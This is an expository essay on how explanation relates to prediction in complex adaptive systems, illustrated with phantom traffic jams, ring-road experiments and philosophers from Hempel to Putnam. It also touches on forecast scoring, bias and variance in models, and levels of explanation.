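# Levels of explanation and the prediction of complex adaptive systems

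## What do explanation, prediction and complex adaptive system mean?

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happens, and a prediction states, before anyone looks, what an observer will find. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to what happens to them. The usual examples are evolving populations, economies, ecosystems and brains. Philosophers, physicists, biologists and social scientists disagree about how far explanations of such systems make them predictable, partly because they use "explanation" and "prediction" in several senses. A traffic jam not caused by an accident is a simple example that can be used to distinguish these senses.

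In 2008 a Japanese group that included the physicist Yuki Sugiyama put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. *An accident?* (2008), an Institute of Physics press release, reports that traffic flowed freely at first, but then small changes of speed travelled backwards around the ring and grew until some cars briefly stopped. The track had no bottleneck, junction or second lane. Such jams, known as phantom jams, seem to occur on real roads too. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* discusses a series of aerial photographs of a highway in which a dense patch appears, turns into a jam, travels upstream and dissolves, all for no obvious reason. Some traffic engineers reply that a highway jam always has a bottleneck behind it if one looks far enough down the road, but that explanation can't apply to the ring.

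### One jam, three explanations

A covering-law explanation derives the thing to be explained from laws and starting conditions. In the most influential version, by the philosopher Carl Hempel, the derivation must be a valid argument from true premises, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument cannot do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities.

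Traffic theorists can do something similar for the jam. Flynn, Kasimov and colleagues (2008), in *Self-sustained nonlinear waves in traffic flow*, treat the cars as a fluid with a density ρ (cars per kilometre) and a speed u. Their first equation is bookkeeping, since cars neither appear nor vanish on a closed track:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

The second describes how drivers adjust:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x = (ũ(ρ) − u)/τ

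Here ũ(ρ) is the speed drivers want at density ρ, τ is the time they take to adjust to it, and p, the "traffic pressure", represents their habit of slowing down early when traffic ahead is getting denser.

Counting cars is enough to work out how fast the back edge of a jam moves, once the flow and density of traffic on either side are known. The speed of the edge is the difference in flow across it divided by the difference in density. Suppose 60 cars per kilometre approach at 30 km/h (a flow of 1,800 cars an hour) and meet a jam in which 150 cars per kilometre stand still. The edge then moves at (0 − 1,800)/(150 − 60) = −20 km/h, or 20 km/h against the direction of travel.

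Whether a jam forms depends on the second equation. Ramadan, Rosales and Seibold (2019), in *Structural Properties of the Stability of Jamitons*, state that in models of this type, evenly spread traffic is unstable when a certain inequality fails, and small disturbances then grow into travelling waves. For the equations above, the inequality fails when −ρũ′(ρ) is greater than c, where ũ′ is the slope of desired speed against density and c = √(dp/dρ) is the speed at which a small disturbance spreads relative to the cars. Roughly, jams form when drivers want to slow down so sharply in denser traffic that easing off early cannot smooth out a disturbance.

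Only the first of the two equations has much claim to be a law. Flynn and colleagues concede that the exact form of ũ is somewhat arbitrary, and other modellers use other forms. Biology and economics have many generalisations that, like the second equation, are narrow in scope and have exceptions, and philosophers still disagree about whether to count them as laws.

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce the behaviour of the whole. In a traffic jam, the parts are drivers, organised in single file, who watch the gap ahead and brake or accelerate after a short delay. If one driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder, the next brakes harder still, and eventually a car stops. The jam then sustains itself. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes how cars leave the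 front at a constant rate while others join at the back. The jam therefore moves backwards, although no car in it reverses.

A statistical explanation shows which factors change the probability of an outcome, or which regularity holds over many cases. For example, freeway traffic breaks down at different volumes even when outside conditions stay the same. Wu and Geistefeldt (2014) therefore calculate the probability of breakdown as a function of average volume or density, instead of using the fixed capacity traditionally given in engineering manuals. The explanation for a jam at five o'clock is then that a jam was likely at that volume. Hempel accepted explanations of this kind. If most patients who take penicillin recover from a streptococcal infection, then the penicillin explains why Jones recovered. But Hempel required the probability to be high, so on his account a jam that occurred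 when the risk was one in ten would have no explanation, even if the estimate of that risk was correct.

The three accounts are compatible because they describe the same cars at different levels of explanation, that is, in different amounts of detail. The fluid equations contain densities but no individual drivers, while the mechanism describes the drivers themselves. Researchers disagree about whether a coarser level can predict better than a finer one, and about the older question of whether an account that predicts nothing explains anything.

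### What a forecast can be about

A forecast may concern a particular event, such as "The first wave will start 80 seconds after the horn." This kind of forecast is hard to get right. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese set-up on a 260-metre ring in Arizona. Waves appeared in all three runs, after 79, 55 and 161 seconds. The longest wait came in the run with 22 cars, although the other two had 21 and a fuller ring should, if anything, jam sooner. In a Japanese ring experiment that Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) described in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, the cars ran smoothly for roughly ten minutes before a jam formed. Density alone evidently does not determine when the first wave starts.

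A forecast may instead give a distribution, meaning how often each outcome will occur over many cases. A road authority might use the breakdown curve to predict that 30 of the next 100 rush hours at a given volume will have jams, but not which 30 will have them.

The target may also be a general pattern, such as the density at which traffic jams form. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 on a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer and jams appeared with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The threshold is not perfectly sharp, since sessions with 28 to 30 cars showed both free and jammed flow at the same density. In a session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, much as jams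 do on real expressways.

The pattern also seems to hold on roads unlike the ring. Free traffic ran at about 40 km/h on the ring and 120 km/h on the expressway that Tadaki and colleagues used for comparison. If drivers need three times the spacing at three times the speed, the ring result implies a critical density of 27 to 30 cars per kilometre on the expressway, which is fairly close to the observed figure of about 25. The researchers already knew that figure, so the match is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction. A more direct test needs highway speeds. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) reach them with a "virtual ring", a line of vehicles on a straight road in which the leading car responds by radio to the last car as if that car were just ahead of it.

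The effect of an intervention is a different target of prediction, because a factor can forecast an outcome well without influencing it. On winter evenings, the number of headlights on a road may predict jams very well, but switching them off would not prevent any jams. Finding out what an intervention does generally requires either trying it or understanding the mechanism well enough to work out the effect. Stern and colleagues tried an intervention after waves had formed in traffic. They had a single car stay close to the traffic's average speed, so that it neither rushed into gaps nor braked hard at the end of them. The table compares the traffic before and during control.

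| Run | What controlled the car | Spread of speeds, m/s (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software, with a target speed set from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C | Software that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 → 1.74 | −28.1% | −2.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect because they compare the first stretch with waves to the best stretch under control. The changes within run A are stronger evidence. The wave nearly vanished at a target of 7.5 m/s, came back when the experimenters raised the target to 8 m/s, faded when they lowered it again and returned after they switched the controller off. That sequence would be hard to attribute to chance. The ring experiment cannot show whether one car could do as much on a highway with several lanes, where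 other drivers can pull into the gap it leaves.

### How to score a forecast

A rule that fits past cases closely may still forecast badly, because a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through any set of points, even where their positions are due to chance. Tadaki and colleagues, for instance, drew a curve through their free-flow measurements to show the typical shape. Its closeness to those points doesn't measure how well it predicts, because the same points determined the curve. To test prediction, researchers fit the rule to some cases and score it on held-out data, the cases they didn't use for fitting.

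A score also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the rule has to beat. For tomorrow's traffic, the baseline might be the average speed on that road, or the speed at the same hour today. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than its baseline.

The commonest score for forecasts of a quantity is R², which uses the average as its baseline:

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors of the rule) / (sum of the squared errors of the average)

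If traffic moved at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h on four held-out evenings and a rule forecast 25, 30, 35 and 45, the rule's errors are 5, 0, 5 and 5, and their squares add up to 75. The average speed was 35, so forecasting 35 every time would have given errors of 15, 5, 5 and 15, whose squares add up to 500. R² is then 1 − 75/500 = 0.85. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule no better than forecasting the average scores 0, and a rule worse than that scores below 0. For example, forecasts of 50, 40, 30 and 20 for the same evenings would score −3.

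R² depends on how much the outcomes varied as well as on the size of the errors, and an R² of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the forecasts were right. If the speeds on the four evenings had been 33, 34, 36 and 37, errors of the same size would have given an R² of −6.5, because forecasting the average every time would have produced smaller errors overall. A low R² can therefore come from a poor rule or from little variation in the outcomes, and it is worth checking which.

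Probability forecasts need another test. Of all the hours given a 30% risk of a jam, about 30% should have one. These forecasts should also be compared with a baseline, because anyone can pass that test by giving the long-run average risk every hour, from which a driver learns nothing specific to today.

### Complex systems, and what adaptation adds

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems* that there is no generally agreed definition of a complex system. Their working description is a system of many interacting components whose joint behaviour goes far beyond the sum of what each does alone. They place such systems between a mechanical clock, which can be predicted accurately, and an unpredictable roll of the dice. Small differences in input to a complex system may have huge effects, and large differences may have hardly any.

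Emergence is the appearance of properties of a whole that its parts lack and that need their own description. For example, a traffic jam can roll backwards through cars that are all driving forwards. Models that specify only how each driver follows the next reproduce such jams. Xu and colleagues' further claim that nobody can deduce emergent properties by analysing the individual components is therefore misleading about cars in a line, though it is true of a car studied by itself.

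On the ring, each driver follows much the same rule from start to finish, so the jam is complex but not very adaptive. Adaptation means that the rule itself can change, and the stadium experiment accidentally included an example. On the first day, the spread of speeds did not grow with the number of cars, even with 40 on the track. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and left that day's sessions, apart from the warm-ups, out of their main analysis. This is defensible if the aim is to study ordinary driving, but it means that the critical density holds only for people who drive in a certain way, and a forecast based on the second day would have failed on the first.

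Drivers adapt on a larger scale when they choose routes. Adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower, an effect called Braess's paradox, because drivers change their routes and crowd the links that lead to the new road. A planner who extrapolated from the old traffic counts would miss this. Species in an ecosystem continually change how they hunt, hide and breed as other species do the same, and these changes alter the environment to which all of them are adapting. A pattern measured in such a system may hold only until the parts respond to something new.

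### Neural networks

Artificial neural networks are an unusual comparison because their builders can inspect every part. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights typically start out random. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and developers usually train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a trained model runs, its weights normally stay fixed.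 The network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because training changes the network and running it normally changes only the text, a forecast about one process need not hold for the other.

For networks, as for populations, societies and brains, the question is which of the four targets we can predict, from which level of description, and how far ahead in time or how far from the conditions in which the system has already been observed.

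## Does a good explanation have to predict?

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought so. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone dips into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then climbs. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms as well, and it rises because it expands more than glass. This is a covering-law explanation, with particular facts (a glass tube, some mercury, hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat) as its premises:

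C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

therefore E (the event)

If an explanation derives an event from facts and laws, anyone who had known those facts and laws in time could have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same logical form and differ only in what people know when they give them. This became known as the symmetry thesis, and it sets a strict standard. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" fails it, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

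In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel later split the thesis into two claims. He maintained that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. He also noted that even astronomers can't forecast from present facts alone. To derive where Mars will be next year, they must assume that no comet will hit it.

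### Predictions that explain nothing

Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply, and that a barometer fell sharply this morning. We can deduce from these premises that a storm will follow, and the forecast is useful, but the barometer's fall does not explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both.

The flagpole example is harder to deal with. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the calculation explains why the shadow is that long. The same law lets one calculate the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in his history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, adds that an astronomer can derive an eclipse from the positions of the sun, moon and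 earth at a later time, though those later positions don't explain it. Hempel had considered requiring the facts in an explanation to come before the event, but decided against it.

Hempel discussed a similar case. Doctors can use Koplik spots, small white spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles, to predict the fever, although the spots don't cause it. He replied that "measles follows Koplik spots" may not be a law, since injecting a little virus into the cheek might produce spots without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer, which would fall in a vacuum chamber even on a sunny day. It doesn't work for the flagpole, because the law about light holds equally well in both directions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* reports that Hempel treated such cases as a practical matter, counting the derivation as an explanation, but a useless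 one. This position is consistent, but it abandons the ordinary distinction between finding out how tall a pole is and finding out why it is that tall, and few philosophers have accepted it.

### Explanations that predict nothing

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked Hempel's claim that any adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction. Paresis is a brain disease that only syphilis causes, so a patient's earlier syphilis seems to explain their paresis. But most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that this patient wouldn't either.

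Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning the Irish sweepstake, although nobody can win without one. A full explanation would include whatever distinguishes the syphilis patients who develop paresis. Hempel gave the example of skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet light causes in some people and not others, presumably because only some are sensitive to it. Doctors may be unable to tell that a patient is sensitive until the cancer appears, but anyone who had known beforehand could have predicted it. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event is part of the only evidence for one of the premises. They can still be well supported. For example, the dark lines in a star's spectrum may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains helium, but they are strong evidence if nothing else could produce them.

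Scriven's other main example was evolution. According to Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), he concluded in 1959 that evolutionary biology's job was to explain, not to predict. Stephen Toulmin similarly argued that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict the emergence of a new species, although many thought it explained a great deal. Hempel replied by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out only describes what happened. The theory of mutation and natural selection cannot explain the extinction without many further facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hempel argued that someone with those facts could also have predicted the extinction, at least probabilistically.

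These replies succeed, but they leave a much weaker claim, that an explanation would have predicted the event if people had known all the relevant facts in time. In evolution and medicine, they seldom do. Biologists and doctors accept many explanations that fall short of Hempel's standard. For example, a doctor who finds untreated syphilis in a patient with paresis seems to have learned something about why the patient has it.

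### What replaced the symmetry thesis

Salmon dropped the requirement that an explanation make its outcome likely. In his statistical-relevance model, a factor C matters to an outcome B in a population A if it changes the probability of B:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

To explain a case, one gives the probability of the outcome in the whole population, divides the population into groups until no further factor changes the probability within any group, and says which group the case belongs to. This excludes irrelevant factors. For example, birth-control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because his probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them.

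The model also allows explanations of unlikely events. Suppose half of all patients with a streptococcal infection recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a penicillin-resistant strain do. If one of those untreated patients recovers quickly, Salmon would explain it by citing the patient's group and its 10% probability of quick recovery. He would cite the same facts if the patient recovered slowly, and he accepted this consequence although he knew many people would find it strange. The explanation predicts a distribution of outcomes, in which about 10 in every 100 such patients should recover quickly, and doctors can check whether they do. It doesn't predict what will happen to this particular patient.

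Probabilities alone cannot identify causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of statistical relevance. If low pressure causes both the falling barometer and the storm, the barometer adds no information about the storm once the pressure is known. The same would be true if the falling barometer lowered the pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm. Salmon later turned to the physical processes that carry an influence from one place to another.

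Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver put mechanisms at the centre of explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They had molecular biology and neurobiology in mind and did not claim that all explanations take this form. A correct account of a mechanism can lack the numbers needed for a forecast. The chain of late-braking drivers explains how a jam forms on a ring road, but we can't tell from it whether the first wave will start after 55 seconds or 161.

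In James Woodward's interventionism, set out most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), roughly, X helps to explain Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must alter X without affecting Y by any other route. Holding the barometer's needle still does not stop the storm. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole's height. Curing syphilis early prevents paresis, so the infection is part of the explanation even though most infected people never develop paresis.

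An interventionist explanation therefore always predicts how the outcome would differ under some change, even if it doesn't forecast the event. Headlights can be used to forecast a winter jam, but they don't explain it in this sense, because switching them off wouldn't prevent the jam. Driving a single car steadily on the Arizona ring did calm the traffic, so the way that car was driven helps explain how the traffic flowed.

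The relationship does not have to be a universal law either. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of a parent's two variants of a gene has an even chance of entering a given egg or sperm cell. The law has known exceptions, but Woodward holds that such generalisations can explain without being laws. The drawback is that nobody can perform some of the interventions. Palaeontologists cannot rerun the Cretaceous without the asteroid, so they have to test their explanation of the extinction indirectly.

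Douglas thinks that philosophers moved too far from prediction when they gave up the symmetry thesis, though she does not want to revive it. She argues that an explanation is a tool for thinking of new predictions, by logic or otherwise, and that scientists should judge it by the testable predictions it generates. She uses "prediction" to mean a claim about something the predictor doesn't yet know, even if that thing lies in the past. An example is a claim about what fossils will turn up in an unexplored layer of rock.

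One of Hempel's own examples fits her view well. In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli explained why pumps could not lift water more than about 34 feet. He proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe and can balance only a column of that height. If so, air should support only about 2.4 feet (34/14) of mercury, which is about 14 times as dense as water, and the column should be shorter on a mountain. Torricelli confirmed the first prediction, and a few years later Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed the second by carrying a mercury column up the Puy-de-Dôme.

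Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* (2013) that philosophers disagree about how much extra support a successful new prediction gives a theory. Such predictions are valuable partly because the new facts, like held-out data, had no part in shaping the explanation. But false theories can also make successful predictions, so Douglas's test is better for identifying explanations worth pursuing than for establishing which are true.

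### When the true model forecasts worse

Even with the right explanation, researchers usually have to estimate its parameters from limited data. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that errors in these estimates can make a true model forecast less accurately than a false one.

Let Y be the outcome in a new case with inputs x, f(x) the true average outcome for such cases, and f̂(x) the forecast of a model fitted to a sample. A different sample would have given a slightly different forecast. The expected squared error, averaged over samples and new cases (E stands for "the average of"), has three parts:

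E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = E[(Y − f(x))²] + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²]

The first term is noise, the scatter that would remain even if the analyst knew f exactly. The second is squared bias, which measures how far the forecasts miss on average because the model has the wrong form. The third is variance, or how much the forecast changes from sample to sample. There are no cross terms because the noise in a new case is independent of the sample. An analyst who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

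Shmueli demonstrates this with a regression on two variables, and numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the evening delay on a road, in minutes above or below its average, really is

Y = x₁ + 0.3x₂ + ε

where x₁ is the number of cars and x₂ the number of lorries, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ε is noise with variance σ² = 1. Busy evenings bring more of both, so cars and lorries have a correlation r of 0.9. An analyst has data from n = 20 evenings. The true model needs two coefficients, while a false model that ignores lorries needs one.

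On evenings like those in the sample, each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/n = 0.05 to the expected error. The true model has no bias, so its expected error is 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10. The cars-only model has a small bias, because lorry traffic mostly follows car traffic. Its coefficient for cars averages 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 instead of 1, so it misses only the part of lorry traffic that does not follow car traffic. That part adds a squared bias of 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.017, so the false model's expected error is 1 + 0.05 + 0.017 = 1.067, slightly lower than the true model's.

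With one omitted variable, measured as here, the simpler model wins when

σ² > nβ₂²(1 − r²)

where β₂ is the omitted variable's true coefficient. In this example the right-hand side is only 0.34. Simpler false models therefore tend to win when data are noisy or scarce, when the omitted factor has a weak effect or hardly varies, and when it closely tracks a factor already in the model. In the road example, the true model takes the lead at 59 evenings.

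A model that forecasts better is not necessarily closer to the truth. The cars-only model is still a bad explanation because it attributes delays caused by lorries to cars. A road authority that relied on it would expect a ban on lorries to have no effect on delays.

Researchers often wrongly assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found only 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those built or tested predictive models properly. She recommends treating explanatory and predictive power as separate dimensions and reporting both. When an explanatory model predicts much less accurately than the best available forecast, that suggests the explanation has left something out.

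### Changed conditions

The statistician Leo Breiman had described a similar division in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Members of one culture assume a particular model of how nature produced the data, such as a linear regression with noise, and interpret its coefficients. Members of the other treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts held-out cases well. Breiman thought that statisticians relied far too heavily on assumed models, and that their conclusions could describe the model instead of nature.

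Breiman also observed that the best predictive models are sometimes very complex. The amount of data explains the apparent conflict with Shmueli's example. Variance shrinks as samples grow, so a forecaster with a lot of data can use many coefficients. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) gives machine-learned weather forecasts and protein structure predictions as examples of accurate prediction without a stated mechanism.

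Linguists have a version of this dispute. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) describe one camp that compares language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false account of their motion. Some members of another camp hold that if a language model predicts people's judgements about sentences better than existing theories do, it is itself the better theory. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that the models can show how language learning could work without showing how it works in people. A network that learned a grammatical pattern without built-in grammar would be evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible, even if children learn the pattern differently.

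Jake Hofman and others proposed a more detailed scheme in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). It classifies studies by whether they focus on particular factors or on forecasting outcomes, and by whether their conclusions should hold only in similar conditions or also after something changes. The combinations give four kinds of modelling, which the table illustrates with traffic.

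| | Similar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Focus on factors** | Descriptive: how much slower is traffic on wet evenings? | Explanatory: how much would a lower speed limit reduce jams? |
| **Focus on outcomes** | Predictive: will this road jam tomorrow? | Integrative: how fast will traffic move once a new lane opens? |

The cars-only model outperformed the true model on a predictive task, which involved evenings like those in the sample. The true model might do better on an integrative task.

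Writers in the rationalist community, centred on the online forum LessWrong, often make this kind of claim. They call a model "gears-level" if it represents a system's parts and how each constrains the others, as one gear turns the next. A black-box model only connects inputs to outputs. John Wentworth and others argue that gears-level models hold up better in new conditions because the parts keep working the same way when their arrangement or surroundings change.

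The road example only partly supports this claim. Suppose a depot closes, and lorry numbers still vary as much as before but no longer rise and fall with car numbers, while each vehicle causes as much delay as it did. The table gives the expected squared error of the two models, both fitted before the closure.

| Evenings in sample | Conditions | True model | Cars-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Before closure | 1.10 | 1.07 |
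| 20 | After closure | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| 100 | Before closure | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 100 | After closure | 1.11 | 1.17 |

With 100 evenings of data, the true model's small lead grows after the closure, as expected from the gears-level argument. With 20, the true model falls much further behind after the closure. While cars and lorries rose and fell together, their effects were hard to separate, and an overestimate of one cancelled an underestimate of the other, but after the closure these errors no longer cancel. A model with the right structure can therefore forecast poorly in new conditions if its parts are poorly estimated.

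Defenders of gears-level models can reply that they need not estimate everything from the same 20 evenings. They could time how slowly lorries pull away at a junction and put the measurement into the model. Knowing the parts gives them this advantage, but it disappears if the parts change, as when the drivers in the Japanese stadium were unusually cautious on the first day.

The evidence on this claim is incomplete. Posner and colleagues cite models of gene activity that had learned which genes tend to be active together but not which genes control which. When researchers tested how well such models predicted the effects of disturbing genes, the models did no better than simpler baselines. This suggests that learned patterns can fail under intervention, but it doesn't show that a mechanistic model would have succeeded. Posner and colleagues also describe networks that predicted planetary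 orbits accurately without learning Newton's mechanics, so success in familiar conditions is poor evidence that a model has learned the underlying mechanism.

A fair test would give two teams the same data and budget, and ask one for a mechanistic model and the other for the best black box it could build. Judges would have to decide which models count as gears-level before seeing any results, or people could reserve the label for models that turned out to work. The teams might fit their models to ring-road sessions with 10 to 25 cars, then forecast sessions with 40 cars, a longer track or one computer-controlled car. The claim would gain support if the mechanistic models were more accurate in the new conditions, and if their advantage grew as conditions differed more from the original sessions. It would lose support if the black boxes were just as accurate, or if the mechanistic models were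 more accurate only where their builders had measured the parts separately, since the extra measurements might then explain the advantage.

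## Can a higher-level explanation predict better than a lower-level one?

The fluid equations for traffic describe how a jam moves without representing individual drivers. Engineers use temperature without tracking molecules, and economists forecast inflation without modelling each shopper. They may do so only for convenience, since the molecules and shoppers could be described too. But some philosophers and scientists think a coarser description can capture causes or regularities that a finer one misses. The dispute is harder to follow because people use "level" for at least three different relations.

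### Three meanings of "level"

David Marr, who studied vision, held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires answers to three questions, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises. At the computational level, the question is what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. At the algorithmic level, it is what steps and representations the system uses, and at the implementation level, how these exist physically. For a rat learning a maze, the problem is to reach the food by a short route. The rat might solve this with an internal map or a memorised list of turns, and in either case the physical system is a network of neurons.

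The answers support different predictions. Predicting whether the rat will use a new shortcut requires knowing its algorithm. A rat with a map might use the shortcut as soon as it opens, but a rat with a list of turns would run past it, so someone who knows only the problem might wrongly predict that the rat will use it. Predicting that a drug which blocks a certain receptor will impair learning requires knowing the implementation. Griffiths and colleagues also warn against inferring the algorithm from successful behaviour. A system may behave as if it followed the rules of logic because logic is the right solution to its problem, even if nothing inside it works like those rules.

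Levels of mechanism relate the activity of a whole to the activities of its working parts. Craver's main example in *Levels* is the rat's spatial memory. The hippocampus, a brain region thought to form a map of a maze, helps the rat navigate. Synapses in the hippocampus contribute to the map by growing stronger, a process called long-term potentiation, and NMDA receptors in those synapses contribute to that process. Marr's three accounts, by contrast, all describe the same whole, as Povich and Craver point out in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*. For example, an algorithm and the neurons that carry it out are one system described in two ways.

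Levels of size only rank things from small to large. A kidney cell and a hippocampal cell are about the same size, but the kidney cell is not part of the mechanism of spatial memory because it contributes nothing to it. Things of very different sizes can also affect each other directly. Craver gives the example of a five-millimetre louse that attaches to a thirteen-metre whale.

Some properties of a whole are aggregates, or sums of the properties of its parts. The mass of the hippocampus is very nearly one. Craver imagines rearranging all its cells into a bust of the Dalai Lama, which would preserve its mass but destroy its spatial map. Adding up the parts is enough to predict the mass, but predicting what the hippocampus does also requires knowing how they are organised. Craver doesn't find this mysterious, since two crossed toothpicks can act as a catapult although neither can do so alone.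 Brains are far harder to predict from their parts, which he attributes to our limited ability to keep track of so many interactions.

### Why there is no single ladder

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six levels, from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and organisms to societies. They proposed that each level had its own science, and that scientists would eventually explain each level's theories using those of the levels below.

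In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), the philosopher William Wimsatt argues that levels are real but untidy. He describes a level as a family of things, usually of similar size, that interact mainly with one another. He pictures levels as peaks on a graph of regularity and predictability against size. Atoms and molecules form sharp peaks because each type has a definite composition. The peaks become lower and broader as things get larger, because larger things vary more in composition and can interact in more ways. Generalisations about them therefore have more exceptions. Where connections within and between levels become dense enough, the levels are no longer distinct, and Wimsatt calls the result a causal thicket. Levels also branch instead of forming a single ladder. Povich and Craver observe that the parts of a star do not correspond to the parts of a starfish, and that it makes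 no sense to ask whether a hippocampus is at a higher level than a horse.

If Wimsatt is right, neither the finest nor the coarsest description is always the best for prediction. A marsupial "squirrel" is more closely related to a marsupial "dog" than to a placental squirrel, but Wimsatt argues that its ecological role probably predicts most of its behaviour better than its ancestry or DNA does. This is plausible for feeding and movement, though presumably not for how it carries its young. His broader claim about peaks is an empirical hypothesis, and Craver notes that nobody has tested it. Gravity, for example, acts on things of very different sizes, including planets, animals and the tiny stones in the inner ear.

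### The case for higher levels

In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. In an ammonia molecule, the nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms, but it passes through to the other side and back some 30 billion times a second. Left undisturbed, the molecule settles into a state with no preferred side. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and obeys the same quantum mechanics, but it never turns into its mirror image, and the sugar that organisms make always has the same handedness. A physicist who generalised from ammonia would wrongly expect sugar to have no preferred handedness. Anderson concluded that larger systems require new concepts and new research, though no new fundamental laws. His argument shows that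 working upwards from the laws is hard, but not that a complete calculation with the right starting conditions would give the wrong answer.

Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that the laws of sciences such as economics group together things that physics does not. According to Gresham's law, people spend debased coins and hoard better ones, so bad money drives out good. Money can consist of coins, strings of shells or marks on a cheque, which have no interesting physical property in common. Someone could in principle describe every past exchange in physical terms, but those descriptions would not help with a new currency, whereas an economist could apply Gresham's law to it at once.

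Jaegwon Kim later turned this argument against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we can't learn how nephrite will behave by testing only jadeite. By the same reasoning, if coins and shells had nothing relevant in common, we would have no reason to expect a law learned from coins to hold for shells. Fodor's defenders can answer that they do have something in common, because people accept both as payment and expect others to. But then whether the law extends to a new currency depends on whether people treat it the same way.

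Putnam gave a simpler example in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A rigid board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches. One could try to derive this result from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the peg and board. Putnam thought such a derivation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would hide the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones.

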